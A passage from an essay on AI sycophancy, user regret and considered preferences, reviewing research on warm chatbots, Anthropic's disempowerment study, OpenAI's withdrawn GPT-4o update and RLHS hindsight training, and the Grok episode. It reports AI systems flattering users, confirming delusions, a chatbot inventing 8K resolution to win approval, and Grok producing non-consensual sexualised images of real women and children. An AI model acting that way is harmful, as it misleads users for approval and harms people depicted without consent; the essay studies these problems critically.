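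The researchers used standard questionnaires and found that the warm versions had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The estimated effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.04 standard deviations, and the range of uncertainty again included zero. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect faded over the weeks.

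People who had discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had only a single session, whereas the political group seemed better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations displaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

These results don't show whether participants would have rejected the warm versions on reflection. Most participants (93 per cent) said they had enjoyed the study, and a user who enjoyed ten minutes of chat and was no worse for it could decide the time was well spent. A user who had hoped to become less lonely would have more reason to reconsider.

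Wanting something more while liking it less isn't necessarily a mistake. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that in a long marriage, the early excitement can fade while a healthy attachment deepens. They think the AI case differs because people also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warm versions. But averaged over the month, people felt about 10 points better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones. Being sad that the chats are over is also quite different from wishing you didn't want them, which is how Frankfurt's unwilling addict feels about his drug.

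### Regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm and regret in ordinary use, drawing on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the research.

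| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many parts of her life | 1 in 6,000 |

One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as technical help, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test, since a grader that rated everything mild would be more than one level off only on the severe cases. The rates are therefore rough, but the differences between topics are large. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential,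 compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. If the woman in the quarrel asked Claude whether her sister was a narcissist and Claude said yes, the conversation might well count.

Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers also looked for "actualised" cases, where the user seemed to have acted on the conversation or adopted its view. For value judgements and actions, these cases received ratings well below average. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to complain that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

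This resembles the job applicant who picks flattery in the moment and would have picked candour in advance, although the figures compare different conversations and don't track whether the same person goes from approval to regret. The researchers also identified many actualised cases because the user expressed regret. A user who writes that she instantly regretted sending a message is unlikely to click thumbs-up, while one who was delighted after sending Claude's draft may never be counted. The low ratings therefore show that some people regret acting on such conversations, but not how common regret is among everyone who acts.

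Transcripts can also miss regret. Someone who damages a friendship with a message Claude wrote has no reason to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations one at a time, so they would miss this regret even if the person complained in a new conversation. They think their counts are probably too low for this reason. In the December sample, they found signs of actualised action distortion in about 1 in 5,600 conversations and of actualised reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100. Even expressed regret may not be a person's considered view. A woman who tells her brother to stop borrowing money may regret it that night but be glad months later.

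Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it were the exception to the drop in ratings. They still rated their conversations above average, and most showed no regret. Some believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Suppose a man ends a friendship because Claude has confirmed his suspicion that his friend is spying on him. He could think about it calmly for weeks and still be grateful to Claude. His approval would not be a considered preference, which has to be informed as well as unhurried. Researchers who only waited a month and asked people again would therefore miss some of the users whom the AI had harmed most.

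The high ratings may also reflect a settled preference for letting someone else decide. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that adults sometimes choose to defer to others without losing anything. For example, a man who finds every message to his former wife exhausting to write might decide, after careful thought, that he would rather have an assistant write them.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, favoured disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained this model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best. This did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Raw thumbs ratings seem to favour such replies more than the preference model does, although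 the model didn't reliably discourage them.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a company can go wrong by relying on first impressions, though it lasted only a few days and so is weak evidence about what people endorse after weeks of use. According to OpenAI, each change in the update, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial by itself. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test comparing the small group trying the new version with people using the old one.

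The expert testers who had doubts about the update were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, then fully withdrew the update, which took about 24 hours.

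OpenAI has since called the launch a mistake and promised to block future launches over doubts like those of its testers, even when A/B tests look good. But the users who liked the update in the A/B test may not have changed their minds. OpenAI took users' feedback into account that weekend, but didn't report whether this group later turned against the update. The complaints could have come mostly from people who had never wanted flattery.

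A four-week A/B test might have helped, since the update's lead could have shrunk, as the warm versions' lead did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But the test might not have revealed the harm to users whose false beliefs the model had confirmed. Those users would have kept clicking thumbs-up if they behaved like the Claude users with false beliefs.

### Losing GPT-4o

The earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Within hours people were posting petitions and protests, many under #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model within days, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In late September the company confirmed that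 ChatGPT might switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had picked.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI said the retired models would remain in the API, which other companies' software uses to access them. But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version of GPT-4o that followed ChatGPT's updates, leaving an older one from November 2024.

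OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so this could still have meant hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also seems to be of all ChatGPT users, although only paying customers had been given the model back. If one user in twenty could choose GPT-4o, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with the choice. Even 2 per cent would mean that few people wanted the model, but usage figures don't measure how carefully those few had thought about it.

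There are two main sources on what the protesters wanted. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6 per cent did both. About two thirds did neither. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. Users wrote about the value of a relationship developed over time, but also argued that the replacement was inadequate and OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable.

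### Attachment or considered preference

Attachment may have distorted the protesters' judgement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief for a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. Some of the posts support this. Lai recounts that a student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own replacements shortly before the final retirement. In it, a psychologist attributes the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones".

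The trial by Kirk and colleagues makes this interpretation more plausible. Participants became sadder about parting from their AI after only four weeks of short conversations, and many of the protesters had probably used GPT-4o for much longer. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If a user thought GPT-4o understood her when it was mostly agreeing with her, she misjudged what she was losing.

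The other interpretation is that OpenAI overrode a considered preference. The protesters had used GPT-4o in their daily lives, so they had far more experience with it than experiment participants have with a chatbot they pick after three exchanges. Some could also compare it with its replacement. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user complains that the new model struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself, and wishes users could still choose the old one. Lai quotes a creative professional who described losing GPT-4o without notice as a huge blow to business.

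Others objected to losing the choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote one, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate. OpenAI conceded some of this when it explained why it had brought GPT-4o back. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work over and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth.

These interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because people can be attached to something and still judge it well. A widow who refuses to sell her house may know exactly what it is worth and that the stairs are hurting her knees. Her attachment would distort her judgement if it kept her from noticing a danger she would care about, such as a failing roof. Similarly, a GPT-4o user might overlook how readily the model agreed with people who were wrong, or that she had stopped ringing her friends.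 If she took such things seriously and still wanted GPT-4o, her preference would be considered, however upset she was.

Public posts can't show how many users were in that position. The hashtag attracted people who had already decided that OpenAI should keep the model. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts in the first nine days, when the shock was fresh, and people may exaggerate both grief and principle for an audience. Lai also found that posts about losing a choice were associated with demands for users' rights, and calls the loss of choice a key catalyst of the protest. That is a reasonable guess, but the analysis compares words within the same posts, so it can't show that one caused the other. The posts do show that some people who wanted GPT-4o gave reasons that OpenAI could have examined.

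The fact that most people moved to newer models without complaint doesn't settle the question either. They may have found those models better or got used to what was left. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like a cold AI more over four weeks, but it's hard to say whether they had corrected a shallow first impression or, like Elster's fox, adapted to the only option they had.

Whether OpenAI acted paternalistically depends partly on its reasons. The company said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people used it and so that it could concentrate on the models most people use. Retiring a product for those reasons doesn't override anyone's judgement for their own good. The switching that began in September is a clearer case of paternalism, because it overrode users' explicit choice only in conversations where OpenAI thought they might need protection.

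Between August and February, paying subscribers could choose between GPT-4o and its successors. That would have been a good time to ask those who kept choosing GPT-4o to spend a few weeks with a newer model, show them how often each model had agreed with people who were wrong, and then let them choose again.

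## Can an AI be built to follow considered preferences?

GPT-4o's remaining users would have learned a good deal about one choice by comparing the model with its successors for a few weeks. Users can't do that for every choice, because an assistant decides dozens of small questions a day, such as whether to mention the other side of a quarrel or how harshly to mark a draft. To follow a user's considered preferences, the assistant would have to infer them from what she has said or done, and both can be misleading.

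### What people can tell an AI about themselves

A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may end up with a very long layover that she never thought to rule out. The example comes from Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which tests whether people communicate their preferences better through instructions or choices. In the experiment, 267 US adults each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 only the person's choices and another only the instructions, and had each predict what the person would pick from 13 new pairs.

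The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for an AI given no information about the person. The three-point gap between the two copies is less than half a question out of 13, but choices also took little effort to collect. Two of the less obvious choices predicted as well as a whole set of instructions.

Much of the difficulty seems to be putting preferences into words. Instructions that Claude wrote from the same 13 choices predicted people's decisions 73 per cent of the time. Results also varied a lot from person to person. The copy given a person's own instructions was more accurate for 28 per cent of people, the copy given their choices was more accurate for 46 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. People had little idea which copy was more accurate for them. Where the copies differed in accuracy,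 56 per cent of participants handed their decisions to the better one, which isn't clearly better than guessing.

These results favour revealed over stated preferences, at least for lotteries. They don't show which is closer to a considered preference, because the researchers scored both copies against people's later choices, made without further reflection. An AI that had perfectly learned someone's habit of choosing flattery would get the top score. Ellis and Huang leave to future research the cases where people's statements and choices conflict, for instance because of present bias.

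One of their findings makes this limit more important. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. Like Savage's first answers about the $2.5 million gamble, this pattern conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. Among people who showed no such reversals, instructions predicted about as well as choices did. With each reversal, up to the four the researchers looked for, the accuracy of instructions fell by 4.1 points and that of choices by 2.6. Instructions may do worse here because such preferences are hard to describe. But Savage changed his answer when he thought about it, so learning from choices may have its biggest advantage among people who would change their choices if they thought about them.

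Instructions and past choices can also conflict. When the researchers supplied both, Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. A provider's training may therefore help determine which kind of preference its AI follows, and few users would find out.

### Recommending what people ideally want

Designers of news feeds faced this problem before chatbot designers did. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models on the answers to predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles.

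In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 articles and were then recommended one of ten others. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Everyone read the recommended article, even those who had declined it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed. All rows except the first and last show ratings out of seven.

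| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual one was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but felt they had gained more from them. This is good evidence that a system can learn the difference between what tempts people and what they approve of, and that some people will value that.

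The study is weaker evidence that the readers were better off. They answered minutes after reading a single article, and nobody checked whether the finance tips saved them money. Asking what people would "ideally" want also gets a quick stated preference, which might change with more thought. And resisting temptation was fairly easy here, because readers had to give up less than a job applicant who chooses criticism over praise. In a check on the first group's data, people's rating of how much they actually wanted to read the ideal system's pick was only about 4 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than for the other system's pick, while their ideal rating was about 15 points higher.

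Khambatta and colleagues suggested letting people ask for more of one kind of article and less of another, regardless of what they clicked on. AI researchers have since tried to learn considered preferences in other ways, by changing how or when they ask people for a judgement.

### Talking it through first

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps a person work out what she means by a value before the system evaluates anything on her behalf. Their first experiment examined respect in a simple game where a blue character gathers apples near other characters' orchards.

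The system sorts recordings of the game into groups and shows the person a typical one from each. She says whether the blue character behaved respectfully, and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others, and she explains why they do or don't matter to her. If this changes her idea of respect, she goes back through the examples. Next, the system looks for a recording it can't judge confidently. If it gives "respectful" a probability of *p* and "disrespectful" a probability of *q*, then:

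uncertainty = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

The system would ask her about the first recording, because probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The language model then reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new recordings. It can then serve as her personal reward model, supplying the scores used to train an AI to behave as she would like.

In an experiment with 21 participants, the system matched people's own verdicts 68 per cent of the time. A version that collected explanations but skipped the reflective exchange matched them 59 per cent of the time, and guessing would have scored 50 per cent. In a second experiment, nine people considered dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. Both sets of participants were small and came from one university, and the researchers didn't use the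 scores to train an AI.

The first experiment shows why a personal model might be worth the effort. Participants judged respect by 12 different features, such as whether the blue character stayed in its own quarter or collected rubbish before apples, and only one pair of people used the same set. A conventional model trained on everyone's judgments combined did no better than guessing.

But conversation wasn't always the most efficient way to learn what someone thought. In the car dilemmas, a small conventional model trained on 30 of a person's verdicts reached 79 per cent. People spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue, while 30 verdicts would have taken roughly 7 minutes, based on the 12 minutes they spent giving 50. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so a newer language model might close this gap. In the apple game, 30 verdicts produced only 59 per cent, so the dialogue was more useful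 there.

### Waiting for the consequences

A job applicant who rates an AI's answer after the employer has replied has already had the pleasure of any flattery, and she knows what harm it did. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS* to train chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

During training, another language model played the customer. It questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and chose which of two such conversations it preferred. In the ordinary version, it chose right after deciding whether to buy. In the hindsight version, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it needed.

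The researchers scored each decision separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. During ordinary training, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of the three on offer had it.

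The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 real people, and half used each one. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
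| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots.

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones, and the simulations can be useful without being perfectly accurate. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims about the product, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making those claims more favorable. If it falsely claims that a television has a certain resolution, the simulated television still lacks that resolution.

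But the researchers had given these customers a requirement, and anyone could check whether a product met it. For the woman who quarrelled with her sister, a simulation would have to predict the sister's reaction using only the woman's account of her. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages. Even real hindsight wouldn't correct the ratings of someone who never learns that he was wrong, like the man convinced that his friend was spying on him.

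### Binding yourself in advance

The job applicant would choose candour a week ahead, so she might want a setting that she couldn't undo on the night. OpenAI's rules don't give her one. Like the person who wanted the lava cake, she would only have to confirm her request, in her case for flattery. This check can catch a careless request, but it wouldn't stop her, because she would still prefer flattery then.

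A delay she had chosen herself could work better, with any change to the setting taking effect the next day. All the consequences would then be in the future, so she would prefer candour, as she did a week ahead, and leave the setting alone. If she had really changed her mind about candour, she could still switch and wait a day.

Binding herself leaves her worse off when she has a good reason for an exception. Say she has already missed the deadline and wants some comfort. Flattery is still worth 6 to her at once but now does no harm later, while candour is worth 2 because it would help with her next application. Holding her to candour then leaves her 4 worse off. On an ordinary night, it leaves her 4 better off, since flattery is worth −2 and candour 2 when she gives later effects their full weight. With these numbers, she should bind herself only if more than half of the nights on which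 she would ask for flattery are ordinary.

An assistant may not be able to tell whether a user has changed her mind or is making an excuse. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls a broader version of this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. He imagines a personalised adviser that keeps one description of its user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice that narrows the gap. A lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat her host has cooked. The adviser mentions her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that she doesn't hold them. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse. The adviser will ignore real changes of mind if it always holds her to her earlier values, but it will go along with every excuse if it always accepts her latest word.

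### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being, which users should be free to turn on or ignore. They would use this training for conversations about relationships, habits and difficult decisions, and ordinary training for tasks such as coding. Users could pick a "concierge" that does as it is told, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its disagreements, but users could overrule it.

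Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it could lead the user to put off looking honestly at the relationship. A training method that scores one reply at a time would never penalise that effect.

They describe several replacements for those scores. The cheapest would reward things a single reply can do, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective, although researchers would first have to show that these lead to better lives. A more expensive method would train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part. The most expensive would follow up with users days or weeks later and favour conversations that left them with less regret or greater clarity.

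Anderson and colleagues propose this mode but report no trial of it. They answer the objection that follow-ups would be intrusive and unreliable by arguing that providers already train on engagement and similar measures, which can also shape people's lives, and that follow-ups could be voluntary and collect very little information. They expect that if providers changed only the product's design, a model trained for approval would keep counteracting those changes. They also admit that labels and interfaces can steer people even when a mode is optional.

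Making the mode optional protects users' freedom but may limit the benefit. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, over half of the people who tried three chatbots chose the sycophantic one, and they might not choose a coach. What improves someone's well-being can also differ from what they want on reflection. A novelist may know that finishing her book will make her miserable for a year, and decide after careful thought to finish it anyway. A mode designed to raise her score on a life-satisfaction questionnaire could give her worse advice, by her own standards, than one that accepted her goal.

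### Steering and borrowed ideals

An AI that helps someone reflect may also influence what they conclude. In interviews after the apple game, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what they meant by respect. Blair and colleagues count this as a success of reflection, and it may be one. But participants talked to the system before giving the verdicts used to test it. If it had persuaded someone to adopt a new definition, her verdicts would have been easier to predict, so some of the nine-point improvement may have come from persuasion. Asking for verdicts again a month later would help show whether the new definitions lasted.

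Lang worries that a user may accept what an adviser tells her about herself because she thinks it knows her better than she does, and that the claim may then become true. His main answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user both have to give reasons, and the adviser can question the user but can't veto or coerce her. The adviser would ask the lapsed vegetarian whether she used to care about eating meat, what she felt when it raised the subject, and what had changed. It would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden and important change than for a small one. Guilt might suggest that she was making an excuse, while a feeling that the old ideal had become foreign to her might suggest a real change. If her answers didn't settle the matter, the adviser would keep its description of her as it was for the time being.

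Lang's proposal is philosophical, and he doesn't build or test an adviser, but one experiment supports his view that an AI should ask before it interprets. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) used an agent that helps people think through major life decisions. The agent sorts a person's thoughts into three groups (feelings and values, practical matters, and past experience) and counts the thoughts and follow-ups in each. Normally it then steers her towards the group with the lowest count, assuming she has neglected it.

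The researchers had the agent stop at these points and ask people why their thoughts were so lopsided. In 28 per cent of 232 cases, people said they had deliberately concentrated on what mattered most. In another 20 per cent, they described a psychological habit, such as rationalising bad feelings, and in 7 per cent they couldn't explain it. People with the same pattern of thoughts often gave different reasons. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and the AI models that checked the researchers' classification agreed with it only moderately. Still, an agent that silently changed the subject would have led some people away from what they had decided to think about.

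Co-reasoning makes influence easier to notice, since a user who hears the adviser's reasons can reject them. It doesn't remove the influence, because the adviser still picks the questions and decides when an explanation is good enough. Lang replies that an adviser with no influence would be useless, that the adviser could use the least intrusive style unless the user asked for more, and that advertisers, friends and social media already influence people all the time. The last point is the weakest, because advertisers don't usually keep a record of a person's hopes and discuss them with her every day.

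People's ideals may also be a poor guide. The reader who would ideally choose finance tips may have picked up that ideal from her parents, and Lang accepts that the person someone hopes to become may be vague, romanticised or contradictory. Philosophers have raised deeper doubts about idealised preferences, but an adviser can handle many ordinary cases by questioning the ideal. It could ask the reader what she wants the tips for, and she might realise that she has no savings to manage and would rather read about gardening. She could have picked up that preference from someone else too, so the adviser should be willing to ask again when her circumstances change.

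### The time it takes

Reflection takes time that many people won't give. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of decisions that tend to mislead people. In the group that worked alone, 94 per cent of those who started finished attentively, in a median of about six minutes. Another group had to consult an AI that encouraged them to reflect and didn't give answers. Only 65 per cent of that group finished, and they took nearly ten minutes.

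Reflection wasn't the only cause of the delay. People who had to consult an AI that gave direct advice took just as long, and 70 per cent of them finished. Both groups had to send a message before each decision and wait up to ten seconds for a reply. Because so many people dropped out, any comparison of the groups' decisions is uncertain.

The results suggest that reflection suits some questions better than others. One task asked people whether they would keep a hotel booking after a better room became available for free. Money they had already spent and couldn't recover shouldn't have affected the decision, but among people working alone, a large payment made them 29 percentage points more likely to keep the booking than a small one did. Direct advice reduced the difference to 16 points, while encouragement to reflect had no significant effect. On two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one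 person to save five, the reflective AI made people's answers more consistent, but not necessarily better, because there can be good moral reasons to treat the two cases differently.

A provider could therefore ask users to reflect only on questions about what they value, especially when the answer will apply for a long time. A 16-minute conversation about how candid an assistant should be averages less than three seconds a day over a year. Having the same conversation before every email would be far too much, and a user asking about a hotel booking probably only wants to know which room to take.

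## When does one user's choice of AI behaviour affect other people?

Suppose the woman who tells her assistant always to take her side has thought about it for a month, read a fair account of sycophancy, and still wants the setting. It would be hard to argue that she had misjudged her own interests. But the argument that users know best what is good for them doesn't apply to her sister's interests.

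Mill's harm principle holds that society may force or pressure an adult only "to prevent harm to others", and never just for his own good. By this principle, a user's right to give an AI an instruction depends on whether it harms other people. The user's later regret, or lack of it, doesn't show whether it does.

Mill thought that some harms to others don't justify interference. Someone who does well in a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, but the losers have no claim against him unless he cheated. Similarly, a job applicant whose AI assistant writes an excellent letter may take the job from someone else, but that's no reason to make the letter worse. The other applicants do have a complaint if the assistant invents a qualification for her.

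He also considered the objection that nobody lives in isolation, so even private vices hurt relatives or set a bad example. He answered that society can tolerate vague effects like these, and should step in when there is definite damage, a definite risk of it, or a broken duty. Nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a policeman who is drunk on duty should be. Circumstances also matter, so Mill would let a newspaper claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but not let someone shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

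A user's choice can harm a particular person, such as someone whose photograph the user alters. It can also push other users to make the same choice in self-defence. When millions of people make such choices, they may change what a society knows, makes or believes, even though no single user's choice would make a noticeable difference.

### Pictures of people who hadn't agreed

xAI, the Elon Musk company that owns the social network X, makes a chatbot called Grok, which has its own public account there. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests. Grok posted the results in public.

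In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

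The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed about 65 per cent as sexualised images of men, women or children, which would make just over three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if it classified every image correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a different measure and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images.

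None of these figures gives the number of victims. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the three million may include pictures Grok made from a text prompt alone, and a picture of an imaginary adult doesn't harm a real person in the same way. But there were certainly victims, including a woman who wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about a sexualised image of herself.

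The people making these requests knew what they wanted, and some might still have wanted it after long reflection. That wouldn't make the requests more acceptable, because the women in the photographs were the ones harmed. Those women couldn't protect themselves by choosing a better setting or by avoiding Grok.

On 8 January, X limited image generation to users who paid for certain features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but the fee did nothing for the women who were still depicted. The following week, X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, to stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. Conger and colleagues report that Grok then did not fulfil most requests for bikinis but still produced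 leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still generate sexual content privately in its app and on its website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

Even a picture made for private use creates the kind of definite risk that Mill thought society could act on, because its owner can share it in seconds. Many people would also object to the picture existing at all, even if nobody else ever saw it.

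Several countries banned Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and was still gathering evidence, with no provisional finding issued. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom also couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for generating such images, because the law it was enforcing didn't cover that. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December, although an EU ban on AI tools that undress people was just taking effect.

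A partisan assistant harms the sister much less directly. If it drafts an unfair message, the woman still has to read it and decide to send it, and her sister can reply. The sister may well be harmed, since in experiments agreeable chatbots have made people less willing to repair conflicts. But a partisan friend might do her similar harm, and liberal societies don't regulate whom people ask for advice.

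### When sensible choices leave everyone worse off

Ana and Ben are moving out of a shared flat and need to divide the furniture and the deposit. Each picks a fair or an aggressive AI agent to negotiate for them. The table shows what each gets, with Ana's result first.

| | Ben picks fair | Ben picks aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks fair | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana picks aggressive | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

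If Ben picks a fair agent, Ana gets 4 with an aggressive agent and 3 with a fair one. If he picks an aggressive agent, she gets 2 with an aggressive agent and 1 with a fair one. She therefore does better with an aggressive agent whatever he picks, and the same is true for him. So both pick aggressive agents and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each with fair ones. Whoever switches from a fair agent to an aggressive one gains 1, and the other person loses 2.

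A provider that looked only at Ana's and Ben's choices would conclude that both wanted aggressive agents. Each does want one, given what the other may do, but neither wants the result of both having one. They can't express that in the settings menu, because each can set only their own agent. Both would accept a rule requiring both agents to be fair.

More reflection wouldn't solve their problem. The job applicant who picked flattery would have chosen differently a week earlier, but Ana could think for a month and still correctly conclude that an aggressive agent was better for her. Following everyone's considered preferences about their own agents would therefore produce the same bad result. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally that AI systems can each be properly aligned and still form a harmful collective.

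Mill discussed a similar case in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined workers who would all benefit if everyone worked nine hours a day instead of ten, although each could gain by working the extra hour while the others stopped. A law limiting the working day would then help the workers act on their own judgement of their interests, without overruling it. So a liberal who opposes paternalism can consistently support a rule against aggressive agents, provided the people it binds would want it.

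The result depends on the payoffs. If two aggressive agents reached no deal, Ana and Ben would each get 0. Against an aggressive agent, a user would then do better with a fair one, getting 1 instead of 0, and neither Ana nor Ben would have a choice that was always best.

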